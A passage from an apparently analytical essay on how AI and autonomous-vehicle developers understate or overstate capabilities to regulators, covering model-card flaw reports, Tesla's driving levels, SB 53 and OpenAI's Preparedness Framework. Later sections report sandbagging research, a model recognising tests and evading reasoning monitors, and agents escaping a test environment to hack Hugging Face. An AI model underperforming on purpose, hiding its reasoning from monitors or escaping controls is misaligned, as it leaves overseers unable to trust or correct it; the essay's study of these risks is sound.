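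The panel thus influenced what counted as a flaw through both the card and the standard of evidence. It had good reasons to ask for more evidence, since a single bad answer proves little about a model that gives different answers to the same prompt. But a company that wanted fewer flaws on record could also raise the standard, without changing its documentation.

The reports also exposed a problem in how the two models were connected. The organisers had set up WildGuard to send harmful requests back to OLMo with added instructions to refuse, instead of inserting a guaranteed refusal. This made jailbreaks easier, and participants couldn't see the setting. McGregor and colleagues conclude that developers should document how the whole system performs. Otherwise, a company could show that its model and its filter each matched their own descriptions, while neither model's card covered the failure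 of the combination.

### The legal advice disclaimer

One participant, a policy researcher, looked for uses that the broad model card implied. The card could be read as supporting legal advice, and OLMo readily gave advice that was partly wrong or invented. The panel then changed the card to disclaim legal advice.

Lawyers had already submitted court papers citing cases that chatbots had made up. McGregor and colleagues expect the disclaimer to make similar harm much less likely among responsible users. The disclaimer also made the card consistent with other OLMo documentation, which already ruled out legal advice but which the participants hadn't seen.

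The same edit also reduced what the Allen Institute was accountable for. Bad legal advice from OLMo contradicted the card before the edit, but afterward another participant with the same evidence would have had no flaw to report, even if OLMo kept answering exactly as before. McGregor and colleagues describe a change to the card but don't mention any change to how OLMo handled legal questions.

The more favourable reading seems right here, mainly because the developers published every change to the card during the event, so anyone can see which use they withdrew and why. If a company quietly replaced one card with another, its customers would see the narrower promise but not the failure that led to it.

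McGregor and colleagues also advise vendors that are unprepared to judge flaw reports about a supported use to consider prohibiting that use. Judging a report about law or medicine can take an expert, and a small vendor may not have one. They add that the vendor should tune the model to refuse such requests. The refusals matter because a vendor whose model refuses legal questions loses customers who want answers, which gives it a reason not to prohibit too much. If it changes only the card, it keeps those customers and no longer has to deal with their complaints. Even with refusals, the advice bases the prohibition on the vendor's staff rather than the danger of the use, so a vendor could reduce its responsibilities by not hiring a lawyer.

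McGregor and colleagues call the panel's edit "denylisting". A vendor that does this treats every use as acceptable until it proves unsafe, then forbids it. Under "allowlisting", the vendor names the acceptable uses, and users should assume that it permits no others. Safety engineers work more like this, gathering evidence that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. AI developers have tended to emphasise how general their models are and then disclaim uses that turn out badly.

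A developer can underclaim with either a denylist or an allowlist. With a denylist, it is responsible for every use it hasn't excluded, but it can exclude each one after the first bad report. With an allowlist, it can leave out legal advice, and then no bad legal answer will contradict the card. The allowlist hurts sales sooner, because a company can hardly sell a general-purpose assistant with a list of three permitted uses. McGregor and colleagues think combining the two is probably best.

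The trial can't show how a company would behave if flaw reports could lead to fines. The organisers inflated OLMo's claims to attract reports, whereas a company facing penalties would be tempted to claim less. They also coached participants whose reports were weak, and an event with no valid flaws would have been a disappointment. OLMo is among the most open language models, and few developers would invite hackers to attack their documentation in public. A more cautious company would probably have its lawyers narrow the card's claims before release, so outsiders would never see a broader version to compare it with.

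### Driving levels and Tesla

Whether a carmaker must follow California's rules for self-driving cars depends on its system's label under J3016, a standard from the engineering body SAE International. The standard sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road and respond to hazards. At Level 3, the system does all the driving under certain conditions, and a person must be ready to take over. A Level 4 system can also bring the car to a safe stop without help, and a Level 5 system can drive in all circumstances.

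Under section 8.2 of J3016, a driving feature's level depends on its maker's design intent, so a feature designed for Level 4 counts as Level 4 even while a test driver supervises it. This prevents a company from calling a prototype Level 2 just because an employee is behind the wheel. But it also makes the level depend on something the company knows better than anyone else.

In California, companies need permits for cars at Level 3 or above, and the permits bring reporting duties. According to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Final Statement of Reasons*, companies testing such cars used to report every time the self-driving mode switched off, even as a precaution. Under the new rules, they report cases where a test driver takes over because a malfunction stops the system from driving reliably. Neither the old nor the new reporting rules cover Level 2 features.

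Tesla sold a package called Full Self-Driving (FSD), including a feature for driving on city streets. By May 2021, its website described a system designed for trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". In letters to the DMV, Tesla claimed far less. Axios' *Tesla says "Full Self-Driving" software doesn't actually make cars autonomous* (2021) reports that the package cost $10,000 and quotes a November 2020 letter in which Tesla listed things the software couldn't recognise or respond to, including road debris, emergency vehicles, construction zones and bad weather. In December, Tesla wrote that even the final release would remain at Level 2. The Deep Dive quotes more of that letter, in which Tesla said it expected no changes that would make the system responsible for the entire driving task.

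Tesla spoke even more plainly on a call in March 2021, according to notes that the California DMV (2021) later released. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had been talking about reaching Level 5 by the end of the year. Tesla's CJ Moore told officials that this did not match "engineering reality" and that Tesla was at Level 2. To reach a higher level, the cars would need to drive one or two million miles for each driver intervention. The 824 cars in the pilot had driven about 153,000 miles in total, so Tesla couldn't have demonstrated that rate even if no driver had ever intervened. In April, the DMV wrote back that Tesla had described the feature as Level 2 "notwithstanding other public messaging", and that the company would seek permits before operating anything higher.

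Widen and Koopman (2021), in *Autonomous Vehicle Regulation, Does Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta Release Comply with Law?*, argued that Tesla had chosen the wrong level and so avoided stricter supervision. Their shorter JURIST essay, *Do Tesla FSD Beta Releases Violate Public Road Testing Regulations?* (2021), gives the details. Level 4 means driving with no expectation that the user will step in, and Tesla's website described a system designed to do that. On this view, a system designed for Level 4 counts as Level 4 even if it performs badly. If so, Tesla's release of test software to customers broke California's rules, which allowed only a manufacturer's employees, contractors or designees to test self-driving cars.

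Widen and Koopman also noticed that Tesla had worded its letters carefully. In November, Tesla discussed what the software could currently do, but not what Tesla was designing it to do. In December, Tesla promised that a "final release" would be Level 2, but it might never issue one if it kept the software in testing indefinitely. They found no clear statement in the letters that the test version itself was Level 2. The DMV's notes of the March call come close to such a statement, but they too describe the level Tesla had reached at that point.

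Tesla had a reasonable argument under the rules of the time. The old definition, which appears struck out in California DMV's *Proposed Regulatory Text* (2025), covered vehicles with the "capability" of driving without human control or monitoring and excluded driver assistance that lacked this capability. But it also referred to the SAE levels, which depend on design intent, so it supported both sides. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith (2021) argued that the rules must cover unfinished systems still being road-tested with human drivers, because otherwise California's provision for testing autonomous vehicles with a driver would apply to nothing.

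Whether Tesla underclaimed depends on whether its letters are compared with the cars' ability or with the company's public ambitions. The evidence about the cars' ability supports Level 2, so the letters were probably accurate on that point and Tesla's website exaggerated. Tesla's public ambitions went well beyond Level 2, and the letters left them out. The case is therefore weak evidence that developers hide what their systems can do, but it shows that a company can place a product in a lower category when dealing with a regulator while selling it as something higher.

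California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) announced that the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading, because the cars could not drive autonomously when Tesla advertised them and still could not. A judge had proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. The DMV put the manufacturing suspension on hold permanently and gave Tesla 60 days to fix the "Autopilot" name. Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". After Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing, California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) confirmed in February that the department would not suspend the dealer licence either.

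Tesla rejects the finding. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations* (2023), it argued that the DMV had known about the names for years and that the case violated its right to free speech. In February 2026 it sued to overturn the decision. Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling* quotes Tesla's complaint that the DMV had "wrongfully and baselessly" labelled it a false advertiser. Tesla also argues that the DMV never proved that consumers were confused.

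On 28 April 2026, California approved new rules for autonomous vehicles that consider what a vehicle is meant to do as well as what it can do now. The definition in the California DMV's *Order to Adopt* covers a vehicle that is "capable or designed with the goal" of operating at Levels 3 to 5. The DMV can use any relevant information to classify a vehicle, including demonstrations by the manufacturer, other regulators' reports and media coverage. A careful letter about current ability is therefore no longer enough to keep a car out of the rules if the company is telling everyone else that the car will soon drive itself. A company could respond by keeping quiet about its plans, but that would make it harder to convince investors to believe in its robotaxis.

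Claiming a lower level of automation gives limited protection from federal rules. According to the digest of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 572* (2025), the 2023 version of a federal crash-reporting order covered Level 2 systems as well as self-driving ones. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, called FSD a "partial automation system" in 2024 but still investigated it.

In October 2026, Tesla renamed Full Self-Driving "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe after Germany called the old name misleading (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*). *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (Claims Journal, 2026) describes the change as a way to help secure approval. In the United States, the product is still called Full Self-Driving (Supervised). *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer* (Osmonbekov,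 2026) describes a Tesla advertisement featuring a 93-year-old driver, who must watch the road throughout under the company's fine print. Older people who can no longer drive well have the most to gain from the product but may also be the least able to supervise it.

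## What model cards report, and the pull toward exaggeration

If rules that rely on a developer's own claims encourage underclaiming, that should eventually show in what developers write about their systems. Surveys of AI documentation find large gaps, but developers publish flattering results much more readily than damaging ones, which looks more like exaggeration than underclaiming.

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed the model card as a one- or two-page record of a model's intended uses, the uses it isn't suited to, and its test results broken down by groups of people. They hoped that people affected by a model could use its card "to pursue remedies", so the idea of holding developers to their cards was there from the start. But they left each developer free to define the intended uses as broadly or narrowly as it liked.

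The proposed card also includes past test results but no guarantee of future performance. Mitchell and colleagues drew partly on the datasheets for electronic components, which often give a typical value and a guaranteed minimum. The card has no place for either. The maker of the triage tool could truthfully fill in every section, including its 92% test result, without stating what accuracy a hospital should expect.

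What a developer leaves out affects how a trigger rule works. If the triage maker omits the tool's limits, it can't later cite them to excuse a failure. If it declares 85% accuracy but omits its test results, an authority can still check the tool against that figure but can't tell whether the figure is too low. If it omits the expected accuracy, the authority can't apply a rule based on stated performance.

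### Limits and disclaimers

The largest survey, *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024), is now old. It analysed the model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, as of October 2022, using keywords to detect which sections each card contained. Fewer than half of the roughly 75,000 models had a card, but the models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads. Of the 32,111 cards, 74.3% had a section on training but only 17.4% had one on limitations.

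Disclaimers, such as a warning that a medical model is not a diagnostic tool, appeared in 11.6% of limitations sections across all cards, but in 89.2% of those for the 100 most downloaded models. The popular cards were also fuller in general, and 47% had an evaluation section, compared with 15.4% of all cards. Legal caution could explain the disclaimers, since developers with many users have more to lose, but a developer that wanted to avoid being held to its claims would also have published fewer test results.

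Large companies nearly always publish restrictions on use. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies, including OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, on 100 yes-or-no questions about their flagship models. The average score was 41, but all 13 companies stated which uses they permit and prohibit, and all published their terms of use. Those terms set out who is liable for what, which can help a developer defend itself in court. Companies that disclose little else still publish these documents, which is a sign of self-protection but doesn't show that they understate what their models can do.

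### Test results

In the Hugging Face survey, the analysis detected performance results in only 26.9% of the evaluation sections, or about 4% of all cards. The true share is probably higher, since a search for section keywords can miss results under other headings. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reports that over 90% of a sample of 100 Hugging Face cards included evaluation metrics. The two studies selected and read their cards differently, so the gap between their figures doesn't measure progress. In the later sample, too, developers often mentioned limitations but rarely described them in depth.

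Of the 13 large companies, 12 published tests of their models' capabilities, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results at launch. Wan and colleagues point out that good capability scores help sell a model, while risk results could help injured customers sue. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that developers of the most advanced models rarely report results on tests of responsible AI, which cover matters such as fairness and privacy. Almost all of the 13 companies publish capability scores, the results they would have most reason to withhold if they were mainly afraid of falling short of their own claims.

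Outsiders can't easily check the scores. Only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts needed to repeat their capability tests. None of the 13 companies disclosed how much the test questions overlapped with its model's training data. A model that has already seen the questions may score well without having the ability the test is meant to measure.

The average transparency score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but this is poor evidence of growing secrecy, although Stanford HAI reports it as a decline in transparency. In 2025, 55 of the 100 questions were new and only nine were unchanged, and Wan and colleagues had deliberately made several stricter. Only seven companies prepared their own reports, compared with 14 the year before. Some companies did stop publishing information they had previously disclosed, such as AI21 Labs' energy use.

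Some of the blanks come from lack of effort. When Wan and colleagues sent companies their draft scores, the companies clarified or updated their answers to about 19 questions on average, and their scores rose by about 10 points. In an experiment by Liang and colleagues, a Hugging Face employee wrote cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending about 40 minutes on each. Over the next three weeks, downloads of those models rose moderately relative to similar models without new cards. The developers had apparently been forgoing some users to save less than an hour's work, so they seem to have neglected the cards rather than left them blank as a strategy.

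Public information about AI agents, products that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as web browsers, has similar gaps. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for 45 pieces of public information about each of 30 leading agents. They found nothing for 135 of the 240 entries on safety, compared with 92 of the other 1,110. The makers of 25 agents disclosed no internal safety results.

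The University of Cambridge announced in its press release, *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, that developers share plenty of data on what their agents can do. That is true of features, but Staufer and colleagues found capability benchmarks for only nine of the 30 agents. Nearly all the agents run on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, so their makers may be relying on test results for the underlying model. Those results can't show how well the finished agent works with its own tools and instructions.

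Regulators may see more than the public does. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) examines the agency's public summaries for all 168 AI devices it authorised in 2024. Only 49 summaries (29.2%) gave both sensitivity, the share of sick patients the device detects, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it correctly clears. Some of the others may have given different measures, because these two don't suit every device. For example, some software sharpens scans without making a diagnosis.

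Other reviews examined the testing behind devices authorised by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A study of 903 AI devices found that 505 had clinical performance studies at the time of clearance, according to Hayes (2025), in *Study: Data lacking for AI-enabled medical devices cleared by FDA*. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* reports that, of all the AI devices authorised up to December 2025, three had been tested for their effect on patient outcomes. A maker can therefore have an accurate figure for how often its software reads a scan correctly but no evidence about whether patients do better.

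### Expected performance

None of these surveys reports how often developers state the performance that users should expect. Wan and colleagues come closest, finding that seven of the 13 companies listed the capabilities they had specifically trained for in the last stage of development. Users can learn from such a list what the company was aiming for, but not how often the model should succeed. Earlier editions of the index had given credit for almost any description of a model's capabilities, even one as broad as "text generation", which a model satisfies by producing any text at all. Wan and colleagues tightened the requirement because such broad descriptions were of no use.

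Benchmark scores don't specify how well a model will perform in use. If a company reports that its model answered 92% of a set of medical exam questions correctly, a hospital still doesn't know how many patients the model will misjudge. After an accident, the company can say that the score applied only to the exam and that it never promised the same result in an emergency department. A developer can therefore advertise its best scores without making a claim about real-world performance that could be tested under a trigger rule.

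This makes it hard to count underclaiming from public documents. When a figure is missing, the result may have been good or bad, or there may be no result at all. Staufer and colleagues write "none found" when they couldn't find information in public and "none" when they could confirm that something doesn't exist. The public record also differs from what an authority would see, because the test in the European Commission's draft refers to the technical documentation. A developer could publish a sparse card and still have a detailed technical file.

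### When outsiders check the claims

A well-known test of a vendor's figures involved a model sold by Epic, a large American maker of hospital records software. The model warned staff which patients were likely to develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic's documentation gave it an "area under the curve" of 0.76 to 0.83. This is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen patient with sepsis above a randomly chosen one without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

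In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong and colleagues (2021) tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. They found an area under the ROC curve of 0.63, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At the alert threshold they studied, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases. It raised alerts in 18% of all stays, and about 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

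Epic replied that the researchers hadn't tuned the model as a hospital should before using it. That may explain part of the gap, but if a developer's figure holds only after tuning, the developer should state that in the documentation, because otherwise it can blame every shortfall on the hospital.

Developers can also exaggerate by choosing which genuine results to publish. Wan and colleagues warn that AI leaderboards are often flawed, citing *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025). *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that Meta privately tested 27 versions of its models on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by users' votes, before releasing Llama 4. The website's operators disputed parts of the analysis. But a company that tests many versions and publishes only the best score will tend to overstate its product's performance, even if every score is real.

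Suppose the triage maker builds 27 versions of its tool, all with a true accuracy of 92%, and tests each on a different group of 1,000 patients. The best of the 27 would score about 93.7% on average, purely by chance. If the maker publishes only that score, it exaggerates the tool's accuracy by 1.7 points, even though the score is real. If it also declares 93.7% as the expected accuracy, an ordinary quarter at 92% would count as a failure under a trigger rule. So rules based on declared performance can discourage this kind of selection if the penalty is large enough.

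### Penalties for claiming too much

American regulators have punished exaggerated claims about AI. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) took action against Workado, which advertised its software for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, the software was only 53% accurate in independent testing on general-purpose text, because Workado had trained the model mainly to recognise AI in academic writing. The final order bars Workado from making claims about the effectiveness of such products without reliable evidence.

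The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which protects investors, has brought cases over companies' claims that they use AI and over claims about what their AI can do. In 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay a total of $400,000 to settle charges over false claims about their use of AI. In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto Automation, a restaurant technology company, had misled investors about its drive-through ordering software. Presto had claimed that the software removed the need for human order takers, but people had to step in on the vast majority of orders. These cases show that companies can exaggerate to investors as well as to customers.

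The FTC and SEC have brought no well-known case against a company for claiming too little about its AI. The legal test in the Workado order would not catch an underclaim, because if the triage maker has good evidence for 92%, it also has good evidence for advertising "at least 85%". Underclaims also produce few complaints. A customer who gets more than the seller promised has little reason to object, and a hospital that turned the product down will probably never learn how good it was.

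Securities law also covers understatement. In the 1960s the SEC sued the mining company Texas Gulf Sulphur over a press release that played down a rich ore discovery, and several insiders for buying shares before the company announced the find. The understatement could harm identifiable people, the shareholders who sold too cheaply. When a developer understates its product's accuracy to escape incident reports, the harm falls on people who don't know that a report is missing. The lack of AI cases about underclaiming therefore doesn't show that it is rare, only that the known penalties fall on exaggeration.

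### How to find out whether a rule causes underclaiming

Sparse documentation can't by itself show that incident rules cause underclaiming, because most of it predates those rules. Liang and colleagues collected their cards in October 2022, before the AI Act became law and before Cattell and colleagues proposed judging flaws against model cards. The EU's reporting duty for high-risk systems still doesn't apply. Developers might have written less in anticipation of such rules, but neglect, lawsuits and fear of competitors are enough to explain the older gaps. Some companies also disclose nearly everything the transparency index covers. IBM scored 95 out of 100, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

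A better test would compare what a company tells buyers and what it tells a regulator about the same product. Almarie and colleagues cite a review which found that the makers of nearly a fifth of the AI devices on the American market advertised capabilities beyond the uses the FDA had cleared. But those makers may have lacked evidence for the wider uses, in which case the official description was honest and the marketing exaggerated. An investigator would need the maker's own test results showing that the wider uses worked before calling the official description an underclaim.

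An authority could compare the accuracy a maker declares with the test reports in the EU technical file. If the declared figure were far below the test results and the maker had not explained the gap as a safety margin, that would be direct evidence of underclaiming, particularly if the sales brochure gave the higher figure.

Even then, the incident rule might not be the cause. Researchers could test this by comparing covered products with similar uncovered ones, before and after the rule takes effect. Suppose the average gap for covered products moves from one point above the test result to three points below it, while the gap for uncovered products moves from one point above to zero. The covered products have fallen by four points and the others by one, so the rule's estimated effect is a three-point drop.

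A fairly small study could detect an effect of that size. If the change in the gap had a standard deviation of three points across products, about 16 products in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a three-point effect. The same chance of detecting a one-point effect would require about 140 in each group.

The AI Act will make the comparison harder, because the duties to declare an accuracy figure and to report incidents take effect at about the same time. Many developers that used to publish no figure will have to state one, so documentation could become fuller even as the stated figures become more cautious. Researchers who only counted blank sections would miss the more cautious figures. To make the comparison, researchers would need to save current cards, brochures and test reports before the high-risk rules start to apply in December 2027, and authorities would have to give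 them access to the technical files afterwards.

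## Capability thresholds and tests that understate a model

Under the Commission's draft, declaring a high figure hurts the maker only when its system falls short of it. Some rules for the most advanced AI models instead give a developer extra duties because a model is capable, even if it never fails. Under such rules, a developer can benefit from a low test result as well as from a low declared figure.

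These rules began as company policies. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes safety frameworks in which developers specify in advance which capabilities would pose intolerable risks without enough safeguards. One example is the ability to help people with only basic technical training make and use biological or chemical weapons. A capability threshold is the level at which the developer must act.

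Suppose a framework requires extra safeguards once a model solves at least 50 of 100 hacking tasks, and the safeguards would delay its release by a month. If the model solves 20 or 90, its developer has little reason to understate the result, because a few points wouldn't change what the framework requires. If the model solves 51, a score two points lower would avoid the delay. In the earlier payoff model, every developer faced some pressure to understate, whereas a threshold concentrates the pressure on developers whose models score close to it.

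A model near the threshold may also get a low score by luck. A model with a true success rate of 55% will solve fewer than 50 of 100 tasks about 13% of the time. If the developer ran three separate sets of 100 tasks and relied on the lowest result, that result would be below 50 about 35% of the time. Relying on the lowest result tends to understate a model's ability, just as publishing the best of 27 leaderboard scores tends to overstate it.

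### How SB 53 makes a company's own policy binding

In January 2026 a California law, SB 53, turned these voluntary frameworks into legal obligations. It requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A developer counts as large if its revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year and it has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

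The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including how it defines and assesses thresholds for catastrophic capabilities. But the law itself sets no thresholds, and according to a California Assembly committee analysis, the bill prescribes no particular standards for what companies disclose. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can bring the case.

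Two hypothetical companies have identical models. One promises not to release a model that solves half of the company's hacking tasks until outside experts have spent two weeks trying to get past the safeguards. The other promises to "apply safeguards appropriate to the model's risk". If both release their models after one week of outside testing, the first company has broken the law and the second almost certainly hasn't, though its customers are no safer.

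The law does more to prevent false statements than loosely worded ones. It prohibits materially false or misleading statements about a model's catastrophic risk, so a company that knew its model could plan a devastating cyberattack and denied it would be liable. But it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so a company can more easily defend a claim that it complied with a framework if the wording has two sensible readings.

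A company can also change the framework without anyone's approval, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. The main deterrent to weakening a promise is therefore embarrassment. That can matter to a company whose staff and customers care about safety, and it may matter more than the fine, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue even for the smallest company covered.

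SB 53's incident-reporting rules are less open to this problem because the law itself defines the incidents, so a developer can't avoid reporting a death by having promised less. Reportable incidents include a loss of control that causes death or injury, and catastrophic harm, meaning more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt or over $1 billion in damage. But a break-in by an AI model that injures nobody and does less than $1 billion of damage counts only if the model deceived its developer to get around controls, in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk.

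The computing threshold gives developers another way to avoid coverage. Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned that more efficient training could produce capable and risky models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. In December 2026 Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish revealed that this had happened with most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier (Faisal 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). SB 53 also counts the computing behind any earlier model that a developer builds on, so McCandlish's figures may not settle which Claude models are covered. But outsiders had greatly overestimated how much computing the biggest models needed, which suggests that they couldn't have checked a developer's claim to be below the threshold. From 2027 California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definition, taking into account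 whether outsiders can verify who is covered.

### What changed in OpenAI's framework

OpenAI's duties changed when it revised its Preparedness Framework. The first version, from December 2023, tracked four kinds of dangerous capability, including persuasion. OpenAI rated each as low, medium, high or critical, and would release a model only if every rating was medium or below with safeguards in place.

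In April 2025 OpenAI took persuasion off the list and dropped the two lower ratings. A model with a high rating now needed safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before release. OpenAI also said it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, though it promised to announce any such change and to stay more protective than the competitor.

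In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI explained that it wanted clearer criteria and a sharper focus on severe harms, and that it planned to handle persuasion through its usage policies and rules for model behaviour. These reasons are sensible, since a long list of mild risks can distract a safety team from the worst ones. But after the change, a model's persuasiveness no longer triggered any duty under the framework, and an outsider would find it harder to prove that safeguards were insufficient than to prove that a rating was too high.

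The revision came five months before SB 53 became law, so fear of California's fines can't easily explain it. Companies already had other reasons to keep their promises flexible. SB 53 added fines for breaking promises that turned out to be too firm.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test came within weeks. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model was the first to reach the framework's "high" level for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, then accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. Nolan (2026) sets out both sides in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

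According to the Midas Project, OpenAI's framework required special safeguards to keep a model at this level from going rogue, for example by deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI had apparently released the model without them. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous", but said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report published with the model. According to the report, the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods.

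The Midas Project thought a high cyber rating was enough to require the safeguards, while OpenAI thought the model also had to be highly autonomous. An extra condition can only reduce the number of models that need the safeguards, and this one was especially hard to test. The 2025 framework had listed long-range autonomy as a research subject and set no threshold for it. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. It relied on its own experts' judgement and on substitute tests, which it said the model had not passed.

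The Midas Project answered that an earlier and weaker OpenAI model already led public rankings for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and wrote that "it doesn’t look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project's best point is that OpenAI should have settled any ambiguity before releasing the model. OpenAI may well have meant the narrower reading all along, but a company that interprets its own rule in the report announcing a new model already knows which reading lets it release the model. SB 53 requires a justification for a material modification and doesn't mention clarifications, so a company also has a reason to call a change a clarification.

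The Attorney General's office would not say whether it was investigating. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, found the alleged violation embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little: "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

California did sue OpenAI in November 2026, but over a different event, in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment in July and hacked Hugging Face. The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. Those laws don't depend on how a company words its safety framework, but the complaint still uses OpenAI's promises against it. It alleges that the company broke its own internal policies and misled the public about its monitoring and secure test environments.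 The state would have had less basis for these allegations if OpenAI had promised less. An OpenAI spokesman told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

### Developers that assume the worst

When OpenAI was unsure how capable GPT-5.3-Codex was, it chose more safeguards for hacking but fewer for autonomy. Fortune (2026) quotes the company as saying it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate cyberattacks but was applying its most comprehensive set of cyber safeguards as a precaution. A developer that wanted the lowest defensible rating could have cited the lack of such evidence and skipped these safeguards.

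Anthropic had taken a similar precaution in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards against helping to make weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic's tests hadn't shown that the model had crossed the threshold that required these safeguards, but the company could no longer rule it out.

Caution has commercial advantages too. When Altman announced that a coding model was the first to be rated high for cybersecurity, he was also telling customers that it was very good with code. Strict rules may also help a company that is already ahead. OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025 but said in August 2026 that the law should go further, and one expert told Fortune (2026) that this could create an obstacle for OpenAI's competitors.

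These cases count against the idea that developers always understate their results. They are also the cases most likely to become known, since a company that errs on the side of safety has good reason to announce it. A company that stopped testing once its model had scored 48 out of 100 would probably publish that score without further comment.

### Why a test score can be too low

Someone who sees only a score of 48 can't tell whether it is accurate or why it might be too low. The developer may have arranged a poor result or made little effort to find out what the model could do, or the model may have done less than it was able to.

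Researchers call strategic underperformance on an evaluation "sandbagging", a definition proposed by van der Weij, Hofstätter and colleagues in *AI Sandbagging* (2024). The paper applies the term to both developers and models. A developer might want a low score to avoid regulation, and a model might underperform to avoid restrictions on itself. To test whether this was technically possible, the researchers made GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus do worse on tests of dangerous knowledge while keeping their scores on ordinary tests about the same. Good general scores therefore don't guarantee that a low score on dangerous knowledge is genuine. However, because the researchers caused the underperformance themselves, the experiment isn't evidence that any company has done it.

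A developer can easily get a low score by not trying very hard to get a high one. Testers call the effort to bring out a model's best performance *elicitation*. It can include giving the model good tools, clear instructions and several attempts. Suppose a model has a one in five chance of solving any given hacking task. With one attempt per task, it will score about 20%. With ten independent attempts, it will solve about 89% of the tasks, far above a threshold of 50%. The higher number matters more if real attackers can see whether a break-in worked and try again when it didn't.

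The developer could truthfully report the 20% and add that it allowed one attempt. SB 53 requires large developers to summarise their risk assessments and the results, but it doesn't say how thorough the tests must be. Developers have reason to stop testing early, because thorough testing costs more and can trigger expensive duties under a threshold rule. They have the opposite incentive on tests that help sell a model. A developer that allowed ten attempts on a mathematics benchmark and one on a hacking test would need to justify the difference.

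A careless developer and a deceptive one may produce identical reports. Intent matters for punishment, but much less for deciding which safeguards a model needs, because an attacker will use whatever ability the model has, regardless of why the test missed it.

### How well outsiders can detect it

Later work suggests that detection is difficult. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute and elsewhere had one team prepare five models, some of them designed to perform below their ability under certain conditions. A second team tried to identify those models but couldn't reliably distinguish them from the others.

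A little extra training consistently brought out what the sandbagging models could do. But it sometimes improved the honest models too, so a higher score afterwards didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. The training can still help a regulator who only needs to know how capable a model can become in other people's hands, provided that the developer gives testers enough access to do it.

A newer problem is that some models can recognise a test. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and in its written reasoning the model noted much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, that it might be under evaluation. According to Transformer, an AI policy publication, the outside evaluator Apollo Research concluded that this made its safety tests of the model much less informative. A model that behaves well when it detects a test may not behave as well in ordinary use.

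The written reasoning is also becoming less reliable as evidence. OpenAI says in its safety overview for Astra that the model could evade the monitors that read this reasoning, and eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* notes that the evasion included some strategic underperformance. OpenAI's evidence came mainly from tests in which researchers told the model to avoid detection, and the company found Astra less likely than Sol overall to violate safety restrictions. The tests therefore show that Astra can hide strategic underperformance, but not how often it would do so without instructions.

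### A model that did worse on safety research

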